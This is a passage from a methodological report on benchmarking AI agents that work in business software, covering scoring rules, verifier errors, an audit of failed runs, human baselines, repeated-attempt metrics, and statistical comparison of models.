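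*MAC-Bench* (2026) tests its checks by taking a complete, correct result, removing one earlier record at a time and seeing which goals now fail. This exposed a check that still passed without a record it should have required. For bof_032, the builder could change only the customer's display name in a correct end state. If five checks then failed, the builder would know that a one-point error loses ten points and could decide whether that was intended.

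### Credit for doing nothing

Some checks already pass when the run starts. If the invoice task's four checks are weighted equally, an agent that does nothing scores 25 percent for leaving all other records as they were. An agent that pays the wrong invoice and closes the ticket gets the same score.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on PowerPoint tasks, requires on principle that an agent score zero if it makes no relevant progress. Interlock excludes a required change from the score if the condition was already true at the start and is still true at the end. It still counts conditions that require something to stay the same, because an agent can break them.

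But keeping them as ordinary points would still reward the idle agent. Interlock can also mark some conditions as essential, and failing one reduces the score for its whole group to zero. If the payment on INV-204 is essential, the idle agent scores zero, but so does an agent that only closes the ticket. PPT-Eval found a similar rule too harsh because it gave zero to an agent that had drawn a required shape but put it in the wrong place. It instead uses a formula that still gives proportional credit when an important condition fails.

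For business records, it makes more sense to award points only for required changes and treat side effects as a separate condition. Agent-Diff does this by setting the score to zero if there is any side effect. The next table applies three rules to the invoice task. The first gives each of the four checks 25 percent of the credit. The second does the same but counts the zero balance only if the payment is correct. The third divides the credit among the payment, the balance and the ticket, and gives zero if anything else changed.

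| What the agent does | Four equal checks | Balance depends on payment | Side effects give zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Only closes T-77 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Pays INV-240 and closes T-77 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Writes off INV-204 and closes T-77 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Does the whole task and changes another customer's phone number | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Does the whole task correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

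The same run counts as complete under all three rules, but the rules score the other runs differently. Under the first two, the agent that damages an unrelated customer's record scores higher than the one that stops early and does no harm. Giving a zero for every side effect is severe when the change is trivial, such as an abandoned draft. A builder who wants a milder rule can subtract points according to the damage, as long as an agent can't earn them back through routine work.

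### How the rule changes the ranking

The choice between partial and full credit also changes which model appears best. These are the 11 models that Shi and colleagues tested on all 106 SaaS-Bench tasks:

| Model | Partial score | Rank | Tasks completed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 1 | 4 | 1= |
| GPT-5.5 High | 43.8% | 2 | 2 | 3= |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 3 | 2 | 3= |
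| GPT-5.4 High | 37.0% | 4 | 4 | 1= |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.1% | 5 | 1 | 7= |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 29.9% | 6 | 2 | 3= |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 7 | 0 | 10= |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 8= | 0 | 10= |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.1% | 8= | 2 | 3= |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash High | 23.3% | 10= | 1 | 7= |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.3% | 10= | 1 | 7= |

GPT-5.4 High ranks fourth by partial score but ties for first when only completed tasks count. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same partial score, but Doubao completed two tasks and Gemini completed none. By the multiplication argument, with 12 checks per task, Claude Opus 4.6's higher partial score should give it about six times as many completed tasks as GPT-5.4 High, but it completed half as many.

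Differences of one or two tasks may be due to chance, so the right-hand ranking is very uncertain. The partial scores use much more of the evidence from each run, so they better distinguish models that rarely finish a task. But they depend on weights and dependencies that another benchmark builder might have chosen differently.

The full completion rate is the relevant measure for a company that wants to hand over work without checking it, because an employee who has to find the one wrong date in a finished expense claim may save little time. The partial score is more useful to a developer, provided the result of each check is reported with it. If a benchmark publishes the result and weight of every check, readers can recompute the ranking under another scoring rule and see whether a model's lead depends on the rule the benchmark's builders chose.

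## Finding out what a low success rate means

The best models in SaaS-Bench fully completed 3.8 percent of the tasks. The all-or-nothing rule explains part of that, but the tasks, the verifier, the harness and the agent can also lower a score. Each possible cause has its own test, and several of the tests need only benchmark runs that are already recorded.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
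|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | Give people or a stronger agent the same tasks under the same conditions | They complete tasks that the agent fails |
| Broken task | Replay the reference solution with the agent's login | The replay fails too |
| False failures | Have people compare failed runs with the request | They find that the agent did the work |
| Unclear instructions | Have several people work from the request alone | They disagree about what it asks for |
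| Step or time limit | Count the runs that end at the limit, then raise it | Many runs end there, and more succeed with extra steps |
| All-or-nothing rule | Look at the result of every check | Many runs miss only one or two minor checks |
| Faulty harness | Record the clicks and keystrokes that reach the application | They differ from the agent's commands |

### Limits, instructions and the harness

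A step limit can hide much of what an agent can do. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 76.5 percent of a set of hard tasks with a limit of 200 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, the reported rate was 44.5 percent, although the count given with it, 86 of 200, is 43 percent. The rate was still rising at 200 steps, and 29 runs reached that limit. If all 29 had eventually succeeded, the rate would have been 91 percent.

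More steps don't help every agent. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark about conflicts between computer-use agents, the human reference solutions average about 10 steps and take at most 18. Raising the limit from 20 steps to 40 added only 1.8 points to Claude Opus 5's pass rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate rose from 3 to 13 percent, but 44.1 percent of its rounds still ended at the limit, and it spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands. An agent stuck in a loop will reach any limit, so many runs ending there doesn't by itself show that the limit is too low.

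In SaaS-Bench, Shi and colleagues found that every model passed fewer checks late in a task than early on. This could be caused by a tight limit, accumulated mistakes, or agents giving up, which is how they explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's short runs. The most common type of failed check was a missing record, which they take as a sign that agents often never attempt the operation. However, the verifier in the Arcturus Digital task also counted invoices as missing when the agent had created them under the wrong customer name, so a missing record doesn't always mean that the agent skipped the work.

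WorkArena++ partly tests whether unclear instructions cause failures, because each workflow comes in one version that spells out the steps and another that gives only a ticket. Boisvert and colleagues found that people solved 93.9 percent of both versions. GPT-4o solved 3 percent of the workflows with the steps spelled out and none of those with only a ticket. Unclear requests can't be the main reason for its low score, since it failed nearly every workflow even when given the steps.

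The harness may also carry out a correct command incorrectly, for instance by dropping a modifier key. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, includes a tool for finding such faults. A controlled desktop application records the mouse and keyboard input it receives, and the tool then checks that clicks reached their targets, drags moved the object, and typed text matches what the agent sent.

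### The audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues measured how often a recorded failure is wrong. They collected public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, rotating among agents or application areas so that none dominated the sample. They set aside eight runs for practice and analysed 150. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from the collection behind AgentRewardBench: 24 from WorkArena and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) and AssistantBench (questions about the live web).

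Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently read all 150 runs, including the screenshots. They labelled each run as a genuine failure, a false failure, a broken task or unclear, and chose a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The human labels were final for these runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the labels the models had agreed on.

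| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

False failures made up 10.7 percent of the sample and broken tasks 4.7 percent. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier marked the run as a failure. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, a search engine returned an error, and then a CAPTCHA blocked the agent's second attempt.

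The 95 percent interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4 to 22.0 percent. WorkArena's figure is zero, but the upper limit of its interval is about 14 percent. The overall figure depends on how many runs came from each benchmark, so it isn't an error rate for computer-use benchmarks in general.

The raters agreed only modestly. The two models agreed on 92.7 percent of all runs, with a kappa of 0.71. The two human groups agreed on 85.6 percent of the 104 runs they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.59, and kappa between a human group and a model was 0.19 to 0.32. The reviewed runs included every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs would probably be higher. Still, the choice of rater matters, since Claude found 7.7 percent of the verdicts on the reviewed runs wrong, while one human group found 20.2 percent wrong.

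Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Publishing only text logs therefore makes a benchmark's errors harder to find.

Dong and colleagues did not audit any passes. Their result shows that some agents deserved a higher score, but false passes could cancel out or outweigh the difference.

### Why the agents failed

The audit also sorted the 122 genuine failures by the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

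| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Kept planning the same approach and found no alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Did something other than what the task specified | 18 | 14.8% |
| Clicked the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Used an invalid command or needed an unavailable one | 6 | 4.9% |
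| Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checked the result badly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Lost information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other, or impossible to tell | 14 | 11.5% |

In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Such a run could fit either of the first two rows, depending on whether the agent noticed that nothing had changed. The two models agreed much less about causes (kappa 0.41) than about verdicts, so the split between those rows is uncertain. It is safer to combine them and say that 46 percent of the genuine failures involved some kind of repetition.

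Dong and colleagues suggest that a program could find many of these runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. They haven't tested the idea, and the program could flag a run by mistake when a page is slow to load. The web runs come from a collection published in April 2025, so current agents may fail for different reasons.

### How verifier errors distort a low rate

Let s be the true success rate. Let f be the false failure rate, the share of successful runs that the verifier fails, and let g be the false pass rate, the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes. Then

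observed rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

Suppose s is 4 percent, f is 10 percent and g is 2 percent. In 1,000 runs, the average results would be:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did the task | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent didn't do the task | 19 | 941 | 960 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 5.5 percent, higher than the true rate. The verifier is five times as likely to reject a successful run as to accept an unsuccessful one, but there are so many more unsuccessful runs that false passes outnumber false rejections. About a third of the passes, 19 of 55, are false.

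The 10.7 percent in the audit is the share of failure verdicts that were false, whereas f is the share of successful runs that the verifier rejected. In the example, f is 10 percent, but only 4 of the 945 failure verdicts, or 0.4 percent, are false. If the same verifier tested an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent, about 9 percent of the failure verdicts would be false.

Confusing the two can make a correction badly wrong. If 10.7 percent of SaaS-Bench's failure verdicts were false failures and all its passes were correct, the best model's true rate would be about 14 percent instead of 3.8 percent. The verifier would then be rejecting 73 percent of successful runs. Nothing suggests that SaaS-Bench's verifiers are that bad, and the audit didn't include them.

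AgentRewardBench measured f directly. Lù and colleagues compared the rules with expert labels and found a recall of 55.9 percent, so f was 44.1 percent. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports f by benchmark, at 8.1 percent for WorkArena and 61.5 percent for WorkArena++. The WorkArena++ figure may be high because the verifiers for its longer workflows were too strict, or because the experts overlooked mistakes in those runs. The WorkArena figure is compatible with the audit's zero. With f at 8.1 percent, if agents truly succeeded in 40 percent of runs and there were no false passes, a sample of 24 failures would contain no false ones more than a quarter of the time. The two studies draw on the same collection of runs, so they are not fully independent evidence.

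If f and g are known, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

s = (observed rate − g) / (1 − f − g).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies its statistical properties. The same algebra applies to a verifier that reads a database. The next table gives the true rate implied by an observed rate of 5.5 percent.

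| | f = 0% | f = 10% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| g = 1% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| g = 2% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| g = 4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

At low success rates, a small change in g matters more than a large change in f. Both have to be estimated from runs that people have labelled, and a sample of 100 runs at a true rate of 4 percent would contain only about four successes for estimating f. The corrected rate therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides one.

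False passes are easy to find when an agent rarely succeeds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed four SaaS-Bench tasks, so a reviewer could inspect every pass in an afternoon. False failures take more work to find because they could be anywhere among the other 102 runs. Reviewers can start with the runs that missed only one check. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* sets a sensible standard for overturning failures. A run still fails if the agent gave an incomplete answer or planned an action but never carried it out.

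The all-or-nothing rule can raise f. Suppose each check rejects correct work 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. A verifier with 12 checks would then fail 22 percent of correct runs. In practice, a faulty check is more likely to reject every correct run of one task and leave other tasks unaffected, which makes the fault easier to find by replaying reference solutions.

Correcting for false failures or broken tasks is unlikely to turn a very low success rate into a high one. The best score on SaaS-Bench is 3.8 percent. If the true rate were 50 percent and there were no false passes, the verifier would have to be rejecting 92 percent of successful runs. If 5 percent of the tasks were broken, removing them would raise the best score only to about 4 percent.

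### Four tasks out of 106

Even a perfect verifier leaves sampling error. If SaaS-Bench's tasks are a sample of the many similar tasks its builders could have written, another sample would give a somewhat different score. These are the 95 percent intervals, calculated with the Wilson method that Dong and colleagues also use:

| Tasks completed | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
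| 0 of 106 | 0% | 0% to 3.5% |
| 2 of 106 | 1.9% | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| 4 of 106 | 3.8% | 1.5% to 9.3% |

The intervals for two and four completed tasks overlap heavily, so the results are weak evidence that the model that completed four is better. Even a model that completed no tasks could have a true rate of 3 percent. A benchmark would need roughly 1,100 independent tasks per model to distinguish true rates of 2 and 4 percent in four out of five comparisons.

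The usual formula for error bars, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, works badly here. For two completed tasks it gives a lower limit below zero, and for none it gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for small benchmarks. It also finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, perform poorly, while Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical methods are more reliable.

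The Wilson intervals may still be too narrow because they treat the tasks as independent. SaaS-Bench's 106 tasks share 23 applications, so an agent that can't operate BigCapital's customer form may fail several tasks for the same reason. The tasks therefore provide less information than 106 unrelated ones would.

### What human baselines add

A human baseline is the success rate of people on the same tasks. It can help distinguish a weak agent from a faulty benchmark, because a task that someone has completed and the verifier has passed must be possible to pass. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long, repetitive computer tasks, people completed 82.62 percent and the best agent, based on GPT-5.4, completed 11.53 percent. Impossible tasks can't explain most of that gap. The human failures are harder to interpret, because people also get tired, misread instructions and make typing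 mistakes.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of people matters. It tested agents on 226 tasks in imitation software. The researchers work at UiPath, which sells automation software, and three of the five agents they tested were versions of UiPath's own. The 136 simple tasks involve single elements of a page, such as a date picker, a menu or a form. Of the 90 complex tasks, 50 involve copying and processing data, and 40 use imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday, the expenses system Concur and a project board. A program checks the application's state or, for some tasks, an answer the agent submits in JSON, a strict text format for data.

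| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% |

Cristescu and colleagues give four reasons for the human success rate of 61.2 percent on complex tasks: long and intricate instructions, JSON that people had to type by hand, sequences of more than 150 steps in which one mistake meant failure, and software they had never used. The paper doesn't measure how much each reason contributed or rule out broken tasks and false failures, which would also lower the human score.

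Two of these reasons make the comparison with agents uneven. A language model can easily write valid JSON, and its training data may include a great deal about Salesforce and SAP. An employee who uses SAP every day would know the software but might still struggle with the JSON. The 61.2 percent therefore reflects beginners working under awkward conditions and is a poor estimate of how well a company's staff would do.

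Cristescu and colleagues nevertheless call it a "realistic ceiling" for current AI systems, but an agent can score higher than an untrained person. They cite a human score of 72.36 percent on OSWorld, and Wang and colleagues report 83.4 percent for Claude Opus 5, although the two figures are not perfectly comparable because OSWorld has been revised.

The reported human score of 61.2 percent on complex tasks is also hard to reconstruct. Scores for the individual task groups range from 50 to 62.5 percent, and weighting them by the stated number of tasks gives about 54 percent. The human results list the project-board tasks as simple, with a score of 100 percent, but including them raises the average only to 58 percent. The reported score equals 41 of 67, and nearly all the agents' complex scores also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 67, so these scores appear to leave out 23 of the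 90 complex tasks.

The agents reached 68 to 87 percent of the human score on simple tasks but only 15 to 32 percent on complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues take this gap as evidence of "fundamental architectural limitations". They argue that if the complex tasks were merely longer, agents would keep the same proportion of the human score.

The length of the complex tasks is enough to explain a steep drop in success, so the drop doesn't prove that the agents had trouble with memory and planning. The complex tasks took people about 7.4 times as many steps as the simple ones. If a complex task were just 7.4 simple tasks in a row, the agent with GPT-5 would complete 0.848^7.4, or 30 percent, and people would complete 0.979^7.4, or 85 percent. The agent's share of the human score would fall from 87 percent to 35 percent without any new weakness, and the actual figure was 32 percent. Multiplication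 is only a rough guide, as the SaaS-Bench results showed. The agents may still have had trouble with memory and planning, and the paper describes runs in which they lost track of which items they had processed.

Comparing scores across screen resolutions gives a better diagnosis. UI-CUBE ran every task at three resolutions, with the same instructions and verifier. Claude completed 89.0 percent of the simple tasks on a 1024×768 screen and 37.5 percent on a 4K screen. Misunderstood requests can't explain that difference, since the requests didn't change. The agent was probably clicking less accurately or misreading smaller text. On complex tasks, the agent with GPT-5 scored 17.9 percent at the lowest resolution, 28.4 percent at the middle one and 11.9 percent at 4K, so a benchmark that used only one resolution could have reported any of these figures.

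### Who took the test, and with what help

The 93.9 percent human score in WorkArena++ comes from a more carefully documented study. Fifteen volunteers watched a 15-minute video, explored ServiceNow on their own for 15 minutes, and then attempted 98 tasks between them. Seven had never used the product before. However, 11 had worked at ServiceNow at some point, some in roles that didn't involve the product, and all 11 had university degrees.

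Unlike the agents, the volunteers also had a panel on the screen that showed whether the task was complete, and they could keep working until it was. This matters because in 39 percent of the genuine failures in the audit, the agent missed or misread feedback, stopped early or failed to check the result. The volunteers had no limit on actions, while the agents had to stop after 50 steps.

Several volunteers changed a ticket's status to closed but didn't press "Update", so ServiceNow never saved the change. The organisers then explained the problem to all the volunteers, and nobody made the mistake again. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this hint can't explain the gap between people and agents, because the agents failed long before they reached that point. That is convincing for GPT-4o, which completed almost nothing, but it would be less convincing for a current agent that did all the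 work except saving the ticket. A fair comparison would give the hint to both people and agents, or to neither.

EntWorld's human baseline is much weaker evidence. Mo and colleagues report 85 percent and mark the figure as "estimated". They say they used expert annotators, but don't give the number of people, their training or any time limit. In the text, they also confuse the human score with the 37.39-point gap between people and GPT-4.1. According to the appendix, all 1,756 evaluated tasks retrieve information, although the paper also describes a method for generating tasks that change records. Even if the 85 percent is accurate, readers can probably infer little from it about how well people would edit records.

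| | UI-CUBE | WorkArena++ | EntWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 97.9% simple, 61.2% complex | 93.9% | 85%, estimated |
| People | Beginners, number not given | 15 volunteers, 11 with experience of working at ServiceNow | Expert annotators, number not given |
| Preparation | None described | 30 minutes | Not given |
| Help or limits | JSON typed by hand | Completion indicator, a hint, no action limit | Not given |

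Better reporting would solve some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biology and chemistry evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, how much time they had and used, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. These details would be just as useful in evaluations that use office software.

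Who should be tested depends on what the score is for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That suits a comparison with people in general. A company deciding whether an agent can process its invoices should test its own accounts staff on the same invoices, with the same verifier. It should consider testing newcomers too, because if trained staff complete a task and newcomers can't, the request probably relies on knowledge that the agent may also lack.

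## Comparing models, runs and dates

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task. That is enough to estimate an agent's average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks if it tried them again.

### On average, at least once and every time

Let θᵢ be the chance that an agent completes task i in one attempt, and let M be the number of tasks. If the attempts are independent, then

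pass@1 = (1/M) × Σ θᵢ

pass@k = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − θᵢ)^k]

pass^k = (1/M) × Σ θᵢ^k.

Pass@1 is the average success rate. An agent that always completes the same 60 percent of the tasks and never completes the rest has the same expected pass@1 as an agent with a 60 percent chance of completing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

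A manager who knew which tasks agent A can do could assign it those and keep the rest, but someone would have to check all of agent B's work. Retrying helps agent B only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, and in business software a failed attempt may make a wrong payment. A benchmark resets the records between attempts, but an accounts department has to find the payment and reverse it. Pass@k therefore overstates what retries would achieve in an office.

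Researchers estimate these measures from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in C of N attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

(C choose k) / (N choose k).

When k equals N, a task counts only if every attempt succeeded. A simpler estimate, (C/N)^k, gives partial credit, so an agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts gets 0.95^20, or 36 percent, of the credit for that task instead of none.

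### Twenty attempts at each ThinkingBox task

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, which agents carry out through tools. These are the 2026 results for six of the models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks completed every time | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
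| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on pass@1, but they differ in consistency, as agents A and B do. Astra completed 231 tasks in every run, while Kimi completed 68. Kimi completed more tasks at least once, with 476 to Astra's 360. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are also nearly level on pass@1, but Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it completed in every run.

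The published pass^20 figures for Kimi and Claude Opus 5 appear to be calculated differently. The unbiased estimate gives no credit for a task with fewer than k successes, so it does little to distinguish models on difficult tasks. Li and colleagues say they use the generous estimate instead. Kimi's 17.60 percent is consistent with that, since its strict count of 68 of 507 tasks would give only 13.4 percent. Claude Opus 5's 47.53 percent, however, is exactly the strict count, 241 of 507. If both models are counted strictly, the gap between them is slightly wider than in the published figures.

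Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, a language model whose wording changes from run to run. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of the customer's replies, and those models flagged 6.3 percent for an unsupported or contradictory statement that could affect the task. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate is probably lower. The flagged rate varied by agent, from 0.4 percent in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9 percent with GPT-5.2.

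Technical errors count as failures too, and pass^20 is very sensitive to them. If 1 percent of a perfect agent's runs crashed for reasons outside its control, its pass^20 would be 0.99^20, or 82 percent. A benchmark that reports pass^k should also report how many runs crashed.

The ranking also varies by type of work. Claude Opus 5 leads overall, but on travel bookings it completed 50.0 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 completed 68.1 percent.

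### The same model with three ways into the software

A model's score also depends on how it accesses the application. Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, ran each of four models as a browser agent, a tool-calling agent and a terminal agent. They used 330 tasks in ServiceNow, 192 in GitLab and 207 in ERPNext. The tool-calling agent had 83 functions for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext.

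In one task, three agents had to order an iPad Pro from the company catalogue. The tool-calling agent found the item but had no function for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket and failed. The browser agent reached the catalogue but could not navigate the page. The terminal agent sent badly formatted requests and tried several wrong addresses, then corrected its mistakes and placed the order.

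The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task across all 729 tasks:

| Model | Tool-calling | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

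Gemini 3.1 Pro is the weakest of the four models in a browser but the second best in a terminal, so a ranking from one interface would be misleading about the other. The choice of interface mattered even more for two smaller open models. Gemma-4-31B completed 25.0 percent of the tasks in a browser and 46.1 percent in a terminal, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 34.8 and 54.5 percent.

Two follow-up experiments explain the low tool-calling scores. Tool-calling agents could not complete 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks with the available functions, so Bechard and colleagues first compared the agents on the 444 tasks, across all three systems, that every type of agent could in principle do. Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 60.0 percent with tools, still below its 78.8 percent in a terminal, because many functions let the agent fill in only some of a record's fields.

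Bechard and colleagues then replaced the long list of functions with a single one that could send any request to the API. With this function, Opus 4.6 completed 79.2 percent of all 729 tasks at an average cost of $0.25. A "tool-calling agent" using the same model can therefore score 39 or 79 percent on the same tasks, depending on its tools. As they acknowledge, this also weakens the case for terminals in particular, because most of the terminal's advantage came from free access to the API. A terminal should still help more with large files or bulk changes, which these tasks rarely involve.

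The browser was better for some operations. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. The terminal agents found what looked like the right API address and received a success message, but the switch to the other user never took effect because it depends on the browser's session. They completed none of these tasks, while the browser agents completed 95 percent. The terminal agents were better at filling in forms, completing 89 percent of those tasks compared with 67 percent for the browser agents.

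Giving an agent both a browser and a terminal helped only if the model chose well between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.0 percent with both, no better than with either alone. On ServiceNow it used the browser for 82 percent of its actions, even though its instructions recommended the terminal for working with data. Claude Opus 4.6 had its best result with both, at 81.4 percent.

The verifiers in this study checked only whether the requested state existed, so some side effects went unnoticed. In an audit of the terminal agents' requests, Bechard and colleagues found duplicate records in 2 of 200 form tasks, and one of those runs had passed. They couldn't audit the browser agents in the same way, because a recorded click doesn't show whether it saved anything. We therefore can't determine from this study which interface causes more accidental damage.

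### Tool search, harnesses and documentation

In OfficePrism, the agent either sees descriptions of all the functions from the start or has to search for one before using it. Liu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and harness under both conditions. Search gave a higher score in 30, the same score in one and a lower score in 19. The median difference was 1.1 points in favour of search, with a range of −9.6 to +11.2 points, and search took more steps in every case.

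Even the small average advantage is doubtful. When Liu and colleagues added tasks after their pilot, they preferred those suited to search if candidates were otherwise equal. They also ran each combination only once, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

The harness made a larger difference. With the same model and the same way of presenting the functions, the median gap between the best and worst of five harnesses was 8.6 points. The largest gap was 15.4 points, for Qwen3.6-plus with search.

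OfficePrism also shows how comparing different sets of models can reverse a result. In the ReAct harness, the median score was 71.2 percent with search and 69.8 percent with the full list, but the search group contained four extra models. Among the ten models tested both ways, eight scored lower with search, and the median difference was 1.4 points in favour of the full list.

The documentation given to an agent can also change its score. In Agent-Diff's experiment from early 2026, Pysklo and colleagues had nine models write code to call APIs. The models attempted every task three times under each of three conditions: with no documentation, with a description of the relevant API, and with descriptions of all four APIs. The relevant description raised the average pass rate by 7.0 points (±2.3). It raised the partial score by only 2.4 points, which could be chance. Pysklo and colleagues suggest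 that documentation mainly helped agents finish simpler tasks. That would fit both results, because tasks with many assertions count for more in the partial score.

Documentation helped most when it contained something the models hadn't learned. On tasks involving Box's recently added hubs, the relevant description raised the partial score by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Documentation could also lower scores, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.9 points on calendar tasks.

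Bechard and colleagues found a similar pattern with complete product manuals. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the manuals raised the terminal agent's score by 4.7 points on ERPNext and lowered it by 6.3 on ServiceNow. ServiceNow's manuals mostly explain how to use the on-screen interface, and the agent spent many of its steps reading them. The demonstrations in SCUBA also helped Claude Sonnet 4 far more than Agent-S2.5, so giving every agent the same help doesn't mean that each benefits equally.

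### Comparing two agents fairly

Two agents should attempt the same tasks, from the same starting data, with the same verifier. The comparison should then use the result of each task, not just the two totals. Bechard and colleagues' ServiceNow results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why. The terminal agent completed 73.6 percent of the tasks and the browser agent 72.4 percent, but they often succeeded on different ones:

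| | Browser agent succeeds | Browser agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal agent succeeds | 188 | 55 |
| Terminal agent fails | 51 | 36 |

Only the 106 tasks on which the agents differ help to decide which is better. If each of these tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, McNemar's test gives about a 77 percent chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed 55 to 51. The results therefore give no reason to prefer one agent.

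The same counts give a margin of error for the difference. If b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one agent completed, and n is the total number of tasks, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The difference here is 1.2 points with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from −4.9 to 7.3. If the agents had disagreed on only 20 tasks, split 12 to 8, the difference would still be 1.2 points but the standard error would fall to 1.4. Intervals for each agent's own score, like those in the previous section, don't reflect this because they don't account for how often the agents agree. CRM-Agent-Bench's top eight systems were within 2.88 points of each other, and leads that small need this kind of comparison.

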